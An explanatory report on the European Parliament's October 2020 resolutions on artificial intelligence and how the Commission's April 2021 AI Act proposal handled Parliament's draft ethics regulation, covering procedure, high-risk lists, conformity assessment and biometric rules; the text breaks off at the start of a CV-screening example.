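# The European Parliament's October 2020 resolutions on artificial intelligence and the Commission's drafting of the AI Act

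## What Parliament can request and who in the Commission answers

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament, the directly elected chamber of the European Union (EU), adopted three resolutions on artificial intelligence (AI), covering ethics, civil liability for harm and intellectual property. The ethics and liability resolutions were formal requests for a law, each with a complete draft regulation attached. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI systems. Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, adopted an amended version in 2024. The Commission had promised AI legislation and published much of its plan before Parliament voted on the resolutions, which makes it harder to establish how much of Parliament's drafts reached the Commission's text.

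### The power to ask

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU laws, which Parliament and the Council can then amend, adopt or reject. *The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (2020), a paper from the European Institute of Public Administration, gives the usual justification, that an independent body should look after the general interest in negotiations and act as a counterweight to differences in size among the member states. Parliament can initiate legislation itself on only a handful of subjects, not including AI. These mostly concern its own affairs, such as its composition, the statute of its members and its right of inquiry.

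Parliament can instead ask the Commission for a proposal, a right it has had since the Maastricht Treaty, according to a European Parliament fact sheet on its powers. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union now allows Parliament to request "any appropriate proposal" where it considers that the EU needs a law to implement the treaties (European Union, 2016). A majority of Parliament's component members must back the request, whereas an ordinary resolution needs only a majority of the votes cast. Parliament had 705 seats in October 2020, so a request needed 353 votes in favour, and an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

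If the Commission makes no proposal, the article requires only that it tell Parliament why. The article sets no deadline and does not bind the Commission to the wording of any draft that Parliament sends with its request.

Ten months before the AI votes, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, confirmed that the Commission decides whether to propose a law unless EU law specifically obliges it to. *Judgment in Case C-418/18 P Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019) concerned a citizens' initiative, through which a million citizens can invite the Commission to propose a law. The organisers wanted to end EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos, and they sued when the Commission declined to act. In dismissing their appeal, the Court relied partly on a comparison with Article 225. It reasoned that Parliament's right to request a proposal does not undermine the Commission's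 power of initiative, so a citizens' initiative cannot undermine it either. The Court added that judges may review such a refusal only lightly, checking for instance that the Commission gave sufficient reasons and made no manifest error. It said this about citizens' initiatives, but it would be odd if a refusal to Parliament met a much stricter standard, given how closely the Court aligned the two rights.

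The deadlines for answering an Article 225 request come from a separate agreement, the *Framework Agreement on relations between the European Parliament and the European Commission* (2010). Under point 16, the Commission had three months from the vote to report on what it would do about the request. It then had to present a proposal within one year or include it in the next year's work programme, its annual list of planned initiatives. If it did neither, it had to give Parliament detailed explanations. For resolutions adopted on 20 October 2020, the reply was due on 20 January 2021 and the proposal on 20 October 2021, unless the Commission used the work-programme option. The agreement expressly left the two institutions' treaty powers unchanged, so the deadlines put political pressure on the Commission but did not make Parliament's requests binding.

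That agreement is no longer in force. Parliament approved a replacement on 11 March 2026, and the two institutions signed it in April, according to the European Commission's *Commission and European Parliament sign agreement fostering closer partnership* (2026). The text that the European Parliament (2026) approved keeps the three-month and one-year limits and adds duties for both institutions that did not apply in 2020. The responsible committee must invite the Commission to discuss the committee's draft report, and Parliament must take account of the expected burden and cost of the law it requests. The Commission must reply in a dedicated communication and, if it refuses, must analyse the alternatives where appropriate.

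### Von der Leyen's pledge

Parliament had reason to doubt that the Commission would act on its requests. In *Parliament's right of initiative* (June 2022), members of the European Parliament regretted that the Commission had not followed up most requests with an appropriate proposal between 2011 and 2019, and that it had generally missed its deadlines.

The change of date in that complaint matches a change of Commission. In July 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, then the candidate for European Commission President, needed Parliament's votes to take office. In her political guidelines she supported a right of initiative for Parliament. That would take a treaty change, but she also offered something she could deliver without one. When Parliament requested a law under Article 225 by a majority of its members, she wrote, "I commit to responding with a legislative act". (Strictly she can only have meant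 a proposal for one, since the Commission does not pass such laws by itself.)

The pledge had conditions. Any response had to respect three principles:

- Proportionality, meaning that a law goes no further than its aim needs.
- Subsidiarity, meaning that the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone.
- Better law-making, the institutions' shared commitments on matters such as consultation and impact assessment.

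The pledge committed the Commission to respond but left the content of the response open. If the Commission judged a requested certificate or authority disproportionate, it could leave it out, propose something else on the same subject and still say that it had kept its word.

Von der Leyen also said she would ask her commissioners to work with Parliament at every stage of designing and debating such resolutions. If they did, the two institutions could have exchanged ideas while the committee was still drafting, and comparing the finished texts would not show where an idea began. Paulo Rangel, the member who drafted Parliament's report on its right of initiative, was fairly satisfied with the new arrangement. In Agence Europe's *Paulo Rangel calls for a direct right of initiative for European Parliament*, he credits her Commission with almost always reacting in time to Article 225 resolutions.

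### Three resolutions, two requests

All three AI texts came out of Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, and each had a rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it to a vote. Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, wrote the report on ethics. The title page of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) lists four other committees as formally associated with it: foreign affairs, internal market, transport and civil liberties. The Legal Affairs Committee approved it by 20 votes to none, with 4 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted it by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). In it, members asked for a regulation setting ethical principles and legal obligations for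 AI, with the heaviest duties on high-risk technologies.

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote the report on liability, in which Parliament asked for common rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm. It drew the widest support of the three, passing by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020). Both requests easily passed the threshold of 353 votes.

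Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, wrote the report on intellectual property. The European Parliament adopted *Intellectual property rights for the development of artificial intelligence technologies* (2020) by 612 votes to 66, with 12 abstentions. That majority would have been more than enough for an Article 225 request, but Parliament instead passed an ordinary own-initiative resolution, which states its views.

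The difference is easy to miss because journalists and officials call both types "own-initiative reports". Petitjean's *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence* explains that all three are own-initiative reports, but that García del Blanco's and Voss's are legislative and Séjourné's is not. The procedure numbers also show the difference. Those for ethics, 2020/2012(INL), and liability, 2020/2014(INL), have an L for legislative initiative, while the one for intellectual property, 2020/2015(INI), does not.

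The Commission's obligations differed by resolution. For the ethics and liability resolutions, it had to propose a law or explain in detail why not, and von der Leyen's pledge applied. Neither the pledge nor the one-year limit applied to the intellectual property resolution, but the Commission still had to reply in writing within three months because the 2010 agreement required that for specific requests in any parliamentary resolution.

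### What the Commission had already begun

In the same guidelines as her pledge to Parliament, von der Leyen also promised to put forward legislation on the "human and ethical implications of Artificial Intelligence" in her first 100 days in office. She made this promise fifteen months before Parliament voted, and the Commission's work on AI policy had begun earlier still. Its officials later told the European Ombudsman (2021), who investigates complaints about EU bodies, that this work went back to an AI strategy of April 2018, a plan coordinated with the member states that December and the ethics guidelines of an expert group. But Parliament had already asked for EU rules in its 2017 recommendations on robotics.

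Von der Leyen's Commission took office on 1 December 2019 and did not produce a bill within 100 days. On 19 February 2020 it published a White Paper on artificial intelligence, a document in which the Commission sets out its thinking and invites comment before it legislates. The White Paper defined an AI application as high-risk only if it met two criteria. First, it had to operate in a sector where significant risks were to be expected. A future law would list those sectors exhaustively, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. Second, the particular use had to be likely to create significant risks. A hospital's appointment scheduling system would fall outside the definition, even though healthcare was one of the example sectors, because a fault in it would not normally endanger anyone.

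A rule that requires both the sector and the use to qualify is a cumulative test. The Commission made exceptions for AI used in recruitment, in situations affecting workers' rights, and for remote biometric identification, all of which it would always treat as high-risk. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance from bodily features, as with facial recognition in a street.

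For applications that met the definition, the White Paper outlined mandatory requirements on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. It also proposed a prior conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Makers of other AI could join a voluntary labelling scheme.

The public consultation on these ideas drew more than 1,200 responses. In July 2020 the Commission then published an inception impact assessment, a short paper that sets out the problem and the options under study and asks for feedback. The options included encouraging industry to regulate itself, creating a voluntary label, and setting binding requirements. These requirements could apply only to a narrow category such as remote biometric identification, to high-risk AI as defined in the White Paper, or to all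 AI.

By the autumn of 2020, Parliament knew that the Commission already planned to legislate on AI, so its requests could hardly trigger a law, though they could still influence what went into it. The European Parliament's *Making Artificial Intelligence ethical, safe and innovative*, the press release on the Legal Affairs Committee's approval of the three reports, noted that a Commission proposal was due in early 2021. On 14 October Didier Reynders, the commissioner for justice, told an online seminar that the Commission intended to legislate the following year. According to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, he spoke of requiring documentation or a test before an AI product goes on the market, an idea already in the White Paper. Governments were also pressing for action. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega,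 2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service, lists calls from the Council in 2017 and 2019 for common AI rules, and in 2020 for concrete proposals built on a risk-based approach.

Given this order of events, a resemblance between Parliament's text and the April 2021 proposal does not by itself show that Parliament influenced the Commission. García del Blanco's report called for an "exhaustive and cumulative list" of high-risk sectors and uses, as quoted by Agence Europe, which is nearly the same as the White Paper's test. If the Commission had kept that test in its proposal, it would have been repeating its own White Paper. The same applies to human oversight and checks before sale. A feature that appeared in Parliament's draft and the proposal but not in the White Paper would be better evidence of influence, though it might still have come from the consultation or the Council.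 Intellectual property is a simpler case, because Parliament observed in the Séjourné resolution that the Commission had not addressed the protection of those rights in AI development.

### Who did the work

The Commission answers Parliament in the name of all its members, but departments called directorates-general (DGs) prepare the text. DG CNECT, the digital department, was responsible for the AI Act. Within it, Directorate A handled AI and digital industry, and the directorate's Unit A2 handled AI policy.

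Other departments handled liability. The justice department, DG JUST, under Reynders, worked on liability rules specific to AI, while the internal market department, DG GROW, was in charge of the Product Liability Directive, the existing EU law on compensation for defective products. Thierry Breton, the internal market commissioner, was responsible for both DG CNECT and DG GROW. Parliament had written its ethics and liability requests in one committee and adopted them on the same day, but in the Commission they went to different departments with different timetables.

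The clearest official record of the AI Act team comes from a meeting held five months after the proposal. On 29 September 2021, staff of the European Ombudsman met remotely with the Commission to discuss how the proposed rules would affect public administrations. Four of the Commission's participants came from unit A2: the head of unit, the head of the AI policy sector, a legal and policy officer and a legal and policy assistant. DG JUST and DG HOME, the home affairs department, sent one representative each. Others came from the Commission's informatics and personnel departments and its Secretariat-General. The minutes name all of the Ombudsman's participants but list the Commission's only by job title.

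They are good evidence of which unit explained and defended the proposal, but not of who wrote a given article or whether that person had Parliament's draft to hand. The Commission does not put its drafters' names on its proposals or routinely publish the versions that departments exchange before the commissioners adopt a final one. The best official evidence of how it treated Parliament's requests between October 2020 and April 2021 is its written replies and the impact assessment that accompanied the proposal, all of which it chose to publish.

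## The ethics regulation that Parliament drafted

Parliament asked for a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state, and drafted one with 24 articles and an annex. The authoritative version is the text adopted in plenary, P9_TA(2020)0275, whose Romanian edition is the European Parliament's *Cadrul de aspecte etice asociate cu inteligența artificială, robotica și tehnologiile conexe* (2020). The Legal Affairs Committee's report has nearly the same wording, but many of its cross-references cite the wrong article. For instance, Article 8 of the committee's version cites Article 14 for the national authorities, which are in Article 18. The adopted text corrects most of these errors, though its Article 14 still cites Article 20 for powers that are in Article 21.

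### Why guidelines were not enough

In April 2019 the Commission's expert group published non-binding ethics guidelines for AI. The European Parliament called such guidance "a good starting point" but said it could not ensure that the people who develop, deploy and use AI act fairly. Parliament argued that ethical principles work only if they are also law and someone is responsible for checking compliance. It added that the law had to be European, because diverging national rules would split the single market.

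Several political groups contributed to this case. The line about a good starting point closely follows a text by Alexandra Geese, a German Green, in *195 Amendments of Alexandra GEESE related to 2020/2012(INL)* on Parltrack, a website that tracks Parliament's records. Voss, the rapporteur on liability, wanted to stress that existing safety and liability law would still apply to AI with certain adjustments, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*. The resolution includes this point too. Mick Wallace, an Irish left-wing member, argues in Parltrack's *19 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2012(INL)* that an ethical framework is "no substitute" for wide-ranging and binding regulation. Parliament responded by turning the principles into legal duties, while saying that the new law should only close existing gaps.

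The evidence for the first argument was fairly good. *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (Evas, 2020), a study by Parliament's research service, cites a 2019 investigation which found that developers saw ethics as impractical and did not use the guidelines. It also cites experiments in which reading ethics guidelines had no significant effect on developers' decisions. The evidence for fragmentation was thinner, because the study's examples are mostly national strategies, such as Denmark's six principles for ethical AI, rather than binding laws that already conflicted. A split market was therefore still a forecast, though this was no legal obstacle, since the EU may also act to prevent barriers that diverging laws would create.

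### The economic estimate

The study's main finding was that common EU action on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. Evas explains that if the Commission turns down a request from Parliament, a 2016 agreement between the institutions obliges it to respond also to an analysis of added value like this one.

She compared three options: no common action, uniform EU rules, and coordinated rules with responsibility shared between the EU and the member states. Very little data existed on how AI spreads through an economy, so the researchers surveyed experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers over several rounds and can revise its views. Forty-three experts agreed to take part and 38 completed the first round. The researchers used the answers to estimate changes in labour demand, labour supply, product demand, investment and productivity,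 and entered these estimates into a computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how a change in one part of an economy affects the rest.

The modelled gain within five years was €182 billion to €244.5 billion and 3.2 to 4.3 million jobs. For 2030, a university catalogue's summary of the study, *Framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), gives ranges of €221 billion to €299 billion and 3.3 to 4.6 million jobs, so the headline figures are near the top of those ranges.

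Evas describes the results as "initial, indicative". There was no established method for such a calculation and no agreed definition of AI, and she accepts that the panel was not strictly representative. A more basic weakness is that the size of the effect came largely from the experts' expectations. The model could calculate the consequences of those expectations but could not test them. Some of the results are hard to believe, such as a 9.3% rise in construction employment under the coordinated option.

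The study also examined only whether the EU or the member states should make the rules, not what the rules should contain, so its figures do not support any particular article in Parliament's draft. MEPs wanted a proper impact assessment before any further legislative step.

### The duties on AI and its users

The draft covers AI, robotics and "related technologies", and the software, algorithms and data they use or produce. Related technologies include anything that can detect "biometric, genetic or other data", which on a literal reading includes a digital thermometer. The law would apply if anyone developed, deployed or used any part of the technology in the EU, even if the software or data were elsewhere.

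Article 5 sets the basic requirement that all of this technology comply with EU law and fully respect human dignity, autonomy, safety and the other rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Parts of it add nothing, such as the requirement to follow data protection law, which already applied. But the Charter is mainly addressed to public authorities, and Article 5 would have directly obliged private developers and users to respect those rights too.

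The heavier duties, in Articles 6 to 12, apply only to high-risk technology. Parliament defined this as technology with a significant risk of harming individuals or society in breach of fundamental rights and safety rules. Whether a technology qualifies depends on its use, its sector and the severity of the harm. Harm includes the loss of a job, an educational opportunity or privacy.

Article 7 requires "full human oversight at any time" and a way for people to regain full control when needed, including by halting the system. García del Blanco's initial position was broader. The passage quoted in Statewatch's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework* calls for human oversight of AI in general, not only high-risk systems.

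Under Article 8, high-risk technology must be secure, have a fall-back plan, perform reliably and indicate how likely it is to make errors. Users must be told that they are dealing with AI, and people must be able to disable a faulty function and return to an earlier safe state. The article also sets two very strict requirements, that all operations be reproducible and that the technology be "easily explainable". Yet Parliament conceded in the same resolution that it is not always possible to explain why a model reached a particular result. A recital, an introductory paragraph that guides how courts read a law, softens the explainability requirement by letting the degree of explanation depend on the context and on how serious an error would be.

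Article 8 also makes "the developer, deployer or user" responsible for showing that the technology complies. A user can be a private individual, and automated driving is listed as a high-risk use, so the owner of a self-driving car might have had to show that its software was secure. Another recital limits each person's responsibility to the extent of their involvement, which would probably have spared the car owner, but the article has no such limit.

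The most absolute wording is in Article 9, under which any software, algorithm or data that high-risk technology uses or produces "shall be unbiased". No developer could promise this if the requirement were taken literally, since almost any dataset represents some groups better than others. But Parliament's text allows differences in treatment that serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate and necessary, and a recital gives public safety, health and the objective requirements of a profession as examples. The text also defines bias narrowly, as a "prejudiced personal or social perception" of people based on their traits.

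The definition makes the duty easier to meet but may be too narrow. If a diagnostic system were less accurate for an ethnic minority because the training data included few people from that group, it might still count as unbiased, since nobody involved need have had a prejudiced perception. Yet MEPs express concern elsewhere in the resolution about this kind of flaw in datasets. The ban on discrimination in the same article might still cover such a system.

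Under Article 10, on social responsibility, high-risk technology must not interfere in elections, spread disinformation or widen the gender gap, and must respect workers' rights and intellectual property. It must also promote "quality education and digital literacy", a requirement that does not suit some high-risk technology, such as software that balances an electricity grid. Article 11 requires national authorities to assess each high-risk technology for its energy use, waste, carbon footprint and other environmental effects.

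Article 12 allows only public authorities to use remote biometric identification in public areas, and only for a substantial public interest. They must tell the public about it and limit it to specific objectives, places and periods. A recital adds that the purpose should be to protect people, not property. Under Article 13, anyone harmed by high-risk technology that breaks the rules has a right to seek redress. Parliament left the detailed rules on compensation to the liability resolution.

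Parliament wrote in a recital that public authorities should assess the effect on fundamental rights before they deploy high-risk technology to support decisions about citizens, but no article makes this a duty.

### The list of high-risk sectors and uses

National authorities would decide what counts as high-risk by applying the general criteria together with an "exhaustive and cumulative list" in the annex. The test is cumulative, like the one in the White Paper. The annex lists eight sectors and, separately, fourteen uses. Parliament did not assign the uses to sectors, but most of them clearly belong to one.

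| Listed sector | Listed uses that clearly belong to it |
|---|---|
| Employment | Recruitment |
| Education | Grading and assessing students |
| Healthcare | Medical treatments and procedures |
| Transport | Automated driving; traffic management |
| Energy | Energy production and distribution |
| Public sector (asylum, migration, border controls, courts, social security) | Allocating public funds; decisions with a significant and direct impact on people's rights |
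| Defence and security | Autonomous military systems |
| Finance, banking, insurance | Granting loans; "trading, brokering, taxation, etc." |
| No clear sector | Electoral processes and political campaigns; waste management; emissions control |

(An exhaustive list should not contain the word "etc.", but this one does.)

The cumulative test causes trouble in the last row. A private consultancy might sell software for choosing which voters see which political message. Political campaigns are a listed use, but a private campaign does not clearly fall within any listed sector, and the areas in brackets in the public sector entry do not include elections. On a strict reading, the software is not high-risk, so Article 10's ban on interfering in elections does not apply to it. Members wrote in the resolution that sector and use should be considered cumulatively, which favours the strict reading,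 although an authority could try to rely on the general criteria alone.

Facial recognition in a shop raises a similar problem. Article 12 applies only to high-risk technology, and the annex lists neither retail as a sector nor biometric identification as a use. The article therefore appears not to apply, although its wording seems to forbid the practice because a shop is not a public authority. The White Paper had avoided this by always treating remote biometric identification as high-risk.

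Parliament's draft would have let the Commission update the list in the annex through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers granted by a law. Parliament and the Council would have had three months to object. Until the Commission added them to the list, the campaign software and the shop's cameras would have been subject to Article 5 and data protection law but probably not to the high-risk duties.

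### National authorities and small firms

Each member state would appoint an independent supervisory authority to decide whether a technology was high-risk (Article 14) and assess whether it complied with Articles 6 to 12 (Article 15). If it complied, the authority would issue a European certificate of ethical compliance (Article 16). A recital allowed the authority to take the developer's self-assessment into account. Developers of AI that was not high-risk could apply for the certificate voluntarily.

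The draft has surprisingly few provisions for what happens when a technology fails, given that Parliament had objected to guidelines because nobody enforced them. No article sets a fine or expressly bars the sale of high-risk technology without a certificate. Article 18 leaves it to member states to take "all measures necessary" to implement the rules. In the resolution, members suggested making the certificate a condition for public contracts and said that schools should aim to use certified systems.

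The authorities would also have had a heavy workload. Besides classifying, assessing, certifying and monitoring technologies, they would set governance standards for all AI, advise companies and run a forum for researchers, industry and civil society. They would be the first point of contact for suspected breaches, each of which would require a compliance assessment. The timetable was also awkward, because the authorities' standards were due by the day the regulation entered into force, but member states had another year to notify the legal provisions setting up the authorities.

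Parliament responded by calling on each member state to provide sufficient funding, without giving a figure, and by telling the new authorities not to duplicate existing regulators' work. Article 15 would have reduced the work somewhat by treating the software and data in an approved technology as compliant too, unless the authority chose to review them.

Whistleblowers would have given the authorities another source of information. Article 19 applies the EU's 2019 directive protecting people who report breaches of EU law. A recital says that organisations working with AI should set up reporting channels and that anyone who uses those channels should be safe from retaliation.

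Small firms were a recurring concern for members, who wanted a "strictly proportionate approach" for them and suggested reusing existing tools, such as the data protection impact assessment, to limit paperwork. Under Article 18, the authorities would give small firms guidance and support. But the draft contains no exemption or lighter procedure for them, so a start-up with a high-risk product would have had the same duties as a multinational. Evas defends the regulation by arguing that small firms also lose out when large corporations shape the debate on AI ethics, which is a reason to have a law but does not reduce the cost of complying with this one.

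### The agency that Parliament dropped

In 2017 Parliament called for a European agency for robotics and AI. García del Blanco took up the idea in his first draft of April 2020, which proposed a European Agency for Artificial Intelligence to coordinate the national authorities and help develop the criteria for the certificate.

Some members wanted the agency removed from the text. Among the committee amendments of 29 May 2020, available on Parltrack, one replaces the agency with the Commission in the passage on the certificate, and another deletes the paragraph on the agency's added value. Cost may have been one reason, since the final resolution notes that entrusting coordination to a European body would have financial implications.

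The adopted text instead assigns coordination to the Commission, to other EU bodies chosen for the purpose, or to both. Members named the EU's cybersecurity agency, its data protection supervisor and the European Ombudsman as examples, and asked the Commission to find the most suitable arrangement. Article 20 still lists substantial tasks, including keeping risk assessments consistent, preparing binding guidelines on how to assess compliance, serving as a centre of expertise and hosting a working group on security and defence. But the Commission could have met the request by carrying out all of these tasks itself.

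The editing missed some references to a European agency. In the explanatory statement attached to the committee's report, García del Blanco still promises that a European agency will harmonise national frameworks. In the Romanian edition of the adopted text, Article 20 still requires "agenția", the agency, to work with as many interested parties as possible.

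## How the April 2021 proposal answered the ethics request

The Commission proposed the AI Act six months after Parliament's vote, within the one-year limit. Like Parliament, it wanted binding duties for high-risk AI. Parliament would have had public authorities certify AI as ethical, but the Commission chose to regulate it much like machinery or toys, whose makers must show that their products meet safety requirements before selling them.

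### The official reply

According to EPRS, Parliament's research service, the Commission answers Article 225 requests by letter. The Commission's letter on ethics was due by 20 January 2021. Parltrack's copy of the procedure file lists the draft report, the committees' opinions, the amendments and Parliament's decision, but no letter from the Commission. The Commission gave a fuller public answer in the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal.

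In its April 2021 proposal, the Commission noted that the ethics resolution included a complete draft regulation. It wrote that, in accordance with von der Leyen's pledge, the proposal "takes into account the aforementioned resolution" while fully respecting proportionality, subsidiarity and better law-making, the three conditions she had attached to the pledge in 2019. The Commission did not say which of Parliament's articles it had accepted, or why it had left others out.

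The memorandum also credited others. The European Council, where heads of state and government meet, had asked in early October 2020 for a clear definition of high-risk AI. On 21 October, the day after Parliament's vote, Council conclusions called for action on the opacity and bias of some AI systems. The memorandum is good evidence that the Commission's officials knew Parliament's draft, but it only weakly suggests that the draft changed what they wrote.

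### The case for product-safety law

In the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), officials compared five options:

- a voluntary labelling scheme
- separate rules for particular sectors or problems
- one law with binding requirements for high-risk AI only
- the same law, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- binding requirements for all AI, whatever the risk

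Of the five policy options it considered, the Commission chose a law with codes of conduct. Parliament's draft does not exactly match any of the five, since it combined heavy duties on high-risk AI with a lighter but still binding duty on all other AI.

For the high-risk requirements, the Commission used a system the EU already applied to machinery, medical devices and toys. A law sets general requirements, standards bodies set the technical details, and the maker shows that its product conforms, sometimes with the help of an outside body. The Commission argued that fitting AI into these procedures would avoid duplication. The maker of an AI-guided medical device, for example, would have the AI requirements checked in the same assessment as the rest of the device. The proposal would not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own approval systems, but later rules for them would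 have to take its requirements into account.

The proposal's use of product-safety law suited Parliament, which did not want new authorities to repeat existing regulators' work. But this kind of law works best when the danger is in the product. An unguarded saw is dangerous in any workshop, whereas whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends partly on who applies and how the employer uses the scores.

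The Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Users would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. These estimates drew on the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Devenyi, Georgiev and de Pierrefeu, 2021), which the Commission ordered through DG CNECT.

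The study became better known for a much higher figure. According to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* (2021), compliance would cost 17% of total investment in AI, or about €29,000 on a €170,000 system. Part of the gap probably comes from work that a careful developer would do anyway.

Axel Voss, Parliament's rapporteur on liability, thought the Commission had left out a major expense, the quality management system that each maker would need. Voss (2022) calculated that setting one up would cut the profits of an average small or medium-sized firm by 40%. He assumed a turnover of €10 million and a 10% margin, which implies a cost of about €400,000. That is a serious objection for a start-up with no such system, but it has little bearing on a medical device maker that already has one.

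The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments before the Commission proposes a law, gave the draft assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. Officials then revised it substantially. The Board's second opinion, *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence*, was positive. The Austrian Parliament lists it under 22 March 2021, a month before the proposal. Members of the European Parliament had asked for a careful impact assessment before any further step, and the Board's initial negative opinion probably led to a better one.

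### Who decides what is high-risk

Under Parliament's draft, a national authority would decide whether a technology was high-risk. The April 2021 proposal instead set criteria that makers would normally apply to their own systems. AI was high-risk if it was a product that already needed an outside check, or a safety component of one, or if its intended purpose was listed in the proposal's Annex III. Makers would not have to wait for an official decision, but they would have a reason to describe a system's purpose so that it fell outside the list.

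The Commission dropped its White Paper's cumulative test, which Parliament had only recently taken up. In May 2020, three months after the White Paper, committee amendments listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Stéphane SÉJOURNÉ related to 2020/2012(INL)* proposed judging sector and use together and drawing up an exhaustive list. Annex III still grouped high-risk uses under eight areas, such as employment and law enforcement, but a system no longer had to pass a separate test on its user's sector. Parliament's list probably did not cover a shop's facial recognition cameras, because retail was not on it. The proposal classified those cameras as high-risk but still left out software for targeting voters.

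The Commission could add uses within the eight areas by delegated act, but a new area would need an amendment to the law. The European Commission (2022) defended this as a matter of legal certainty in its reply to critical questions from the Dutch Senate about the proposal. It had listed systems whose risks had already appeared or probably would soon.

### Who checks

The two texts differ most on who should assess high-risk AI. Parliament wanted a national authority to assess every high-risk technology and issue a certificate. Under the Commission's proposal, the makers of most AI listed in Annex III would do the conformity assessment themselves. Outside bodies would generally check AI built into products that already needed an outside check.

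The European Commission told the Dutch Senate that remote biometric identification would get an outside assessment too. This somewhat overstated what its proposal required, since Article 43 let makers of these systems choose an internal check if they had applied the EU's harmonised standards.

According to CAIDP's *European Parliament Adopts Resolutions on AI*, two digital rights groups, Access Now and European Digital Rights (EDRi), had argued before the proposal that anyone who develops or deploys an AI system should have to prove, through a mandatory human rights impact assessment, that it does not violate human rights. The proposal was less strict because, although it made developers produce the proof, it also let them judge the result. Academic lawyers also criticised the role of the standards bodies, which are private organisations dominated by industry. A developer that followed their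 standards would be presumed to comply, so these bodies, rather than the legislature, would decide much of what "human oversight" or "accuracy" meant in practice.

In its reply to the Dutch Senate, the European Commission called self-assessment combined with strong later enforcement "an effective, proportionate and realistic solution". It pointed out that nobody was checking most of these systems before sale, and that other EU and national laws would continue to apply. Makers would have to register their stand-alone high-risk systems in a public EU database. If self-assessment worked badly, the Commission could require outside checks by delegated act. It had also argued in the memorandum that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop.

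The argument about capacity is strong, because the authorities Parliament proposed would have had to examine every high-risk system with staff who mostly had not been hired yet. But limited capacity is a better reason to start with self-assessment than to keep it. Later enforcement also depends on someone noticing a problem, which is hard when the harm is that an applicant was not offered an interview.

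### Duties that the Commission narrowed or dropped

Parliament wanted a basic duty on all AI to respect fundamental rights, but the proposal did not include one. For ordinary AI, the European Commission wanted "only very limited transparency obligations", such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. It reasoned that existing law on data protection, discrimination and consumer rights already applied. Those laws did apply, but Parliament's duty would have bound private companies to the Charter directly, which existing law does only in part.

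The Commission did not repeat Parliament's promise that high-risk AI "shall be unbiased", but its own wording was hardly more realistic. Article 10 required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and few large datasets are free of errors.

Several of Parliament's other requests fared worse:

- **Defence.** The Commission excluded AI made or used exclusively for military purposes, because defence falls under the EU's separate foreign and security policy.
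- **Redress.** The proposal gave people harmed by AI no right to complain or seek redress. The European Commission expected them to use existing laws, with better records from AI makers to help the authorities pursue a case.
- **Environment.** In place of Parliament's compulsory assessment of energy use and waste, the Commission offered to encourage voluntary codes of conduct.
- **Whistleblowers.** Parliament's article protecting people who report breaches disappeared.

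The Commission went further than Parliament on enforcement by proposing fines, which Parliament's draft did not include. Article 71 allowed fines on companies of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for the most serious breaches. The Commission also proposed a European Artificial Intelligence Board to coordinate the national authorities, which Parliament had left the Commission free to arrange.

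### Biometrics and prohibited practices

Parliament's draft had no list of banned AI, but members wrote in the resolution that the law should include mandatory measures against practices that would "undoubtedly undermine fundamental rights". The day after the vote, EDRi and Access Now called for a "bold, bright-line approach" that went beyond AI ethics (EDRi, *Attention EU regulators*, 2020). Article 5 of the Commission's proposal did ban AI that manipulates people subliminally or exploits the vulnerability of groups such as children, where this is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also banned social scoring by public authorities, meaning rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse as a result.

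The fourth ban was on live remote biometric identification by the police in publicly accessible places. The police could use it only to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes. Each use needed prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, except in urgent cases, and had to be limited in time and place. The Commission added that the article was not itself a legal basis for such surveillance, so a country that wanted it would have to pass its own law.

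Parliament's Article 12 reserved facial recognition for public authorities, whether they used it live or on recorded footage. The Commission was stricter with the police, at least for live use, and more lenient with everyone else. Its AI proposal allowed a shopping centre to use facial recognition if the system met the high-risk requirements, but the Commission relied on data protection law to stop most such uses.

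The ban came after an argument with members of Parliament. When some of them wrote to complain about a leaked document, von der Leyen (2021) replied that the document did not reflect the Commission's final position, and agreed that mass surveillance could have a chilling effect on democratic principles. In another reply to members, the European Commission defended the technology by citing possible benefits, including helping visually impaired people and finding missing children. The first example has little to do with police cameras, so it does little to justify the exceptions.

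### A CV-screening tool under both texts

Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview for management jobs. The tool was trained on the chain's past appointments, most of which went to men.

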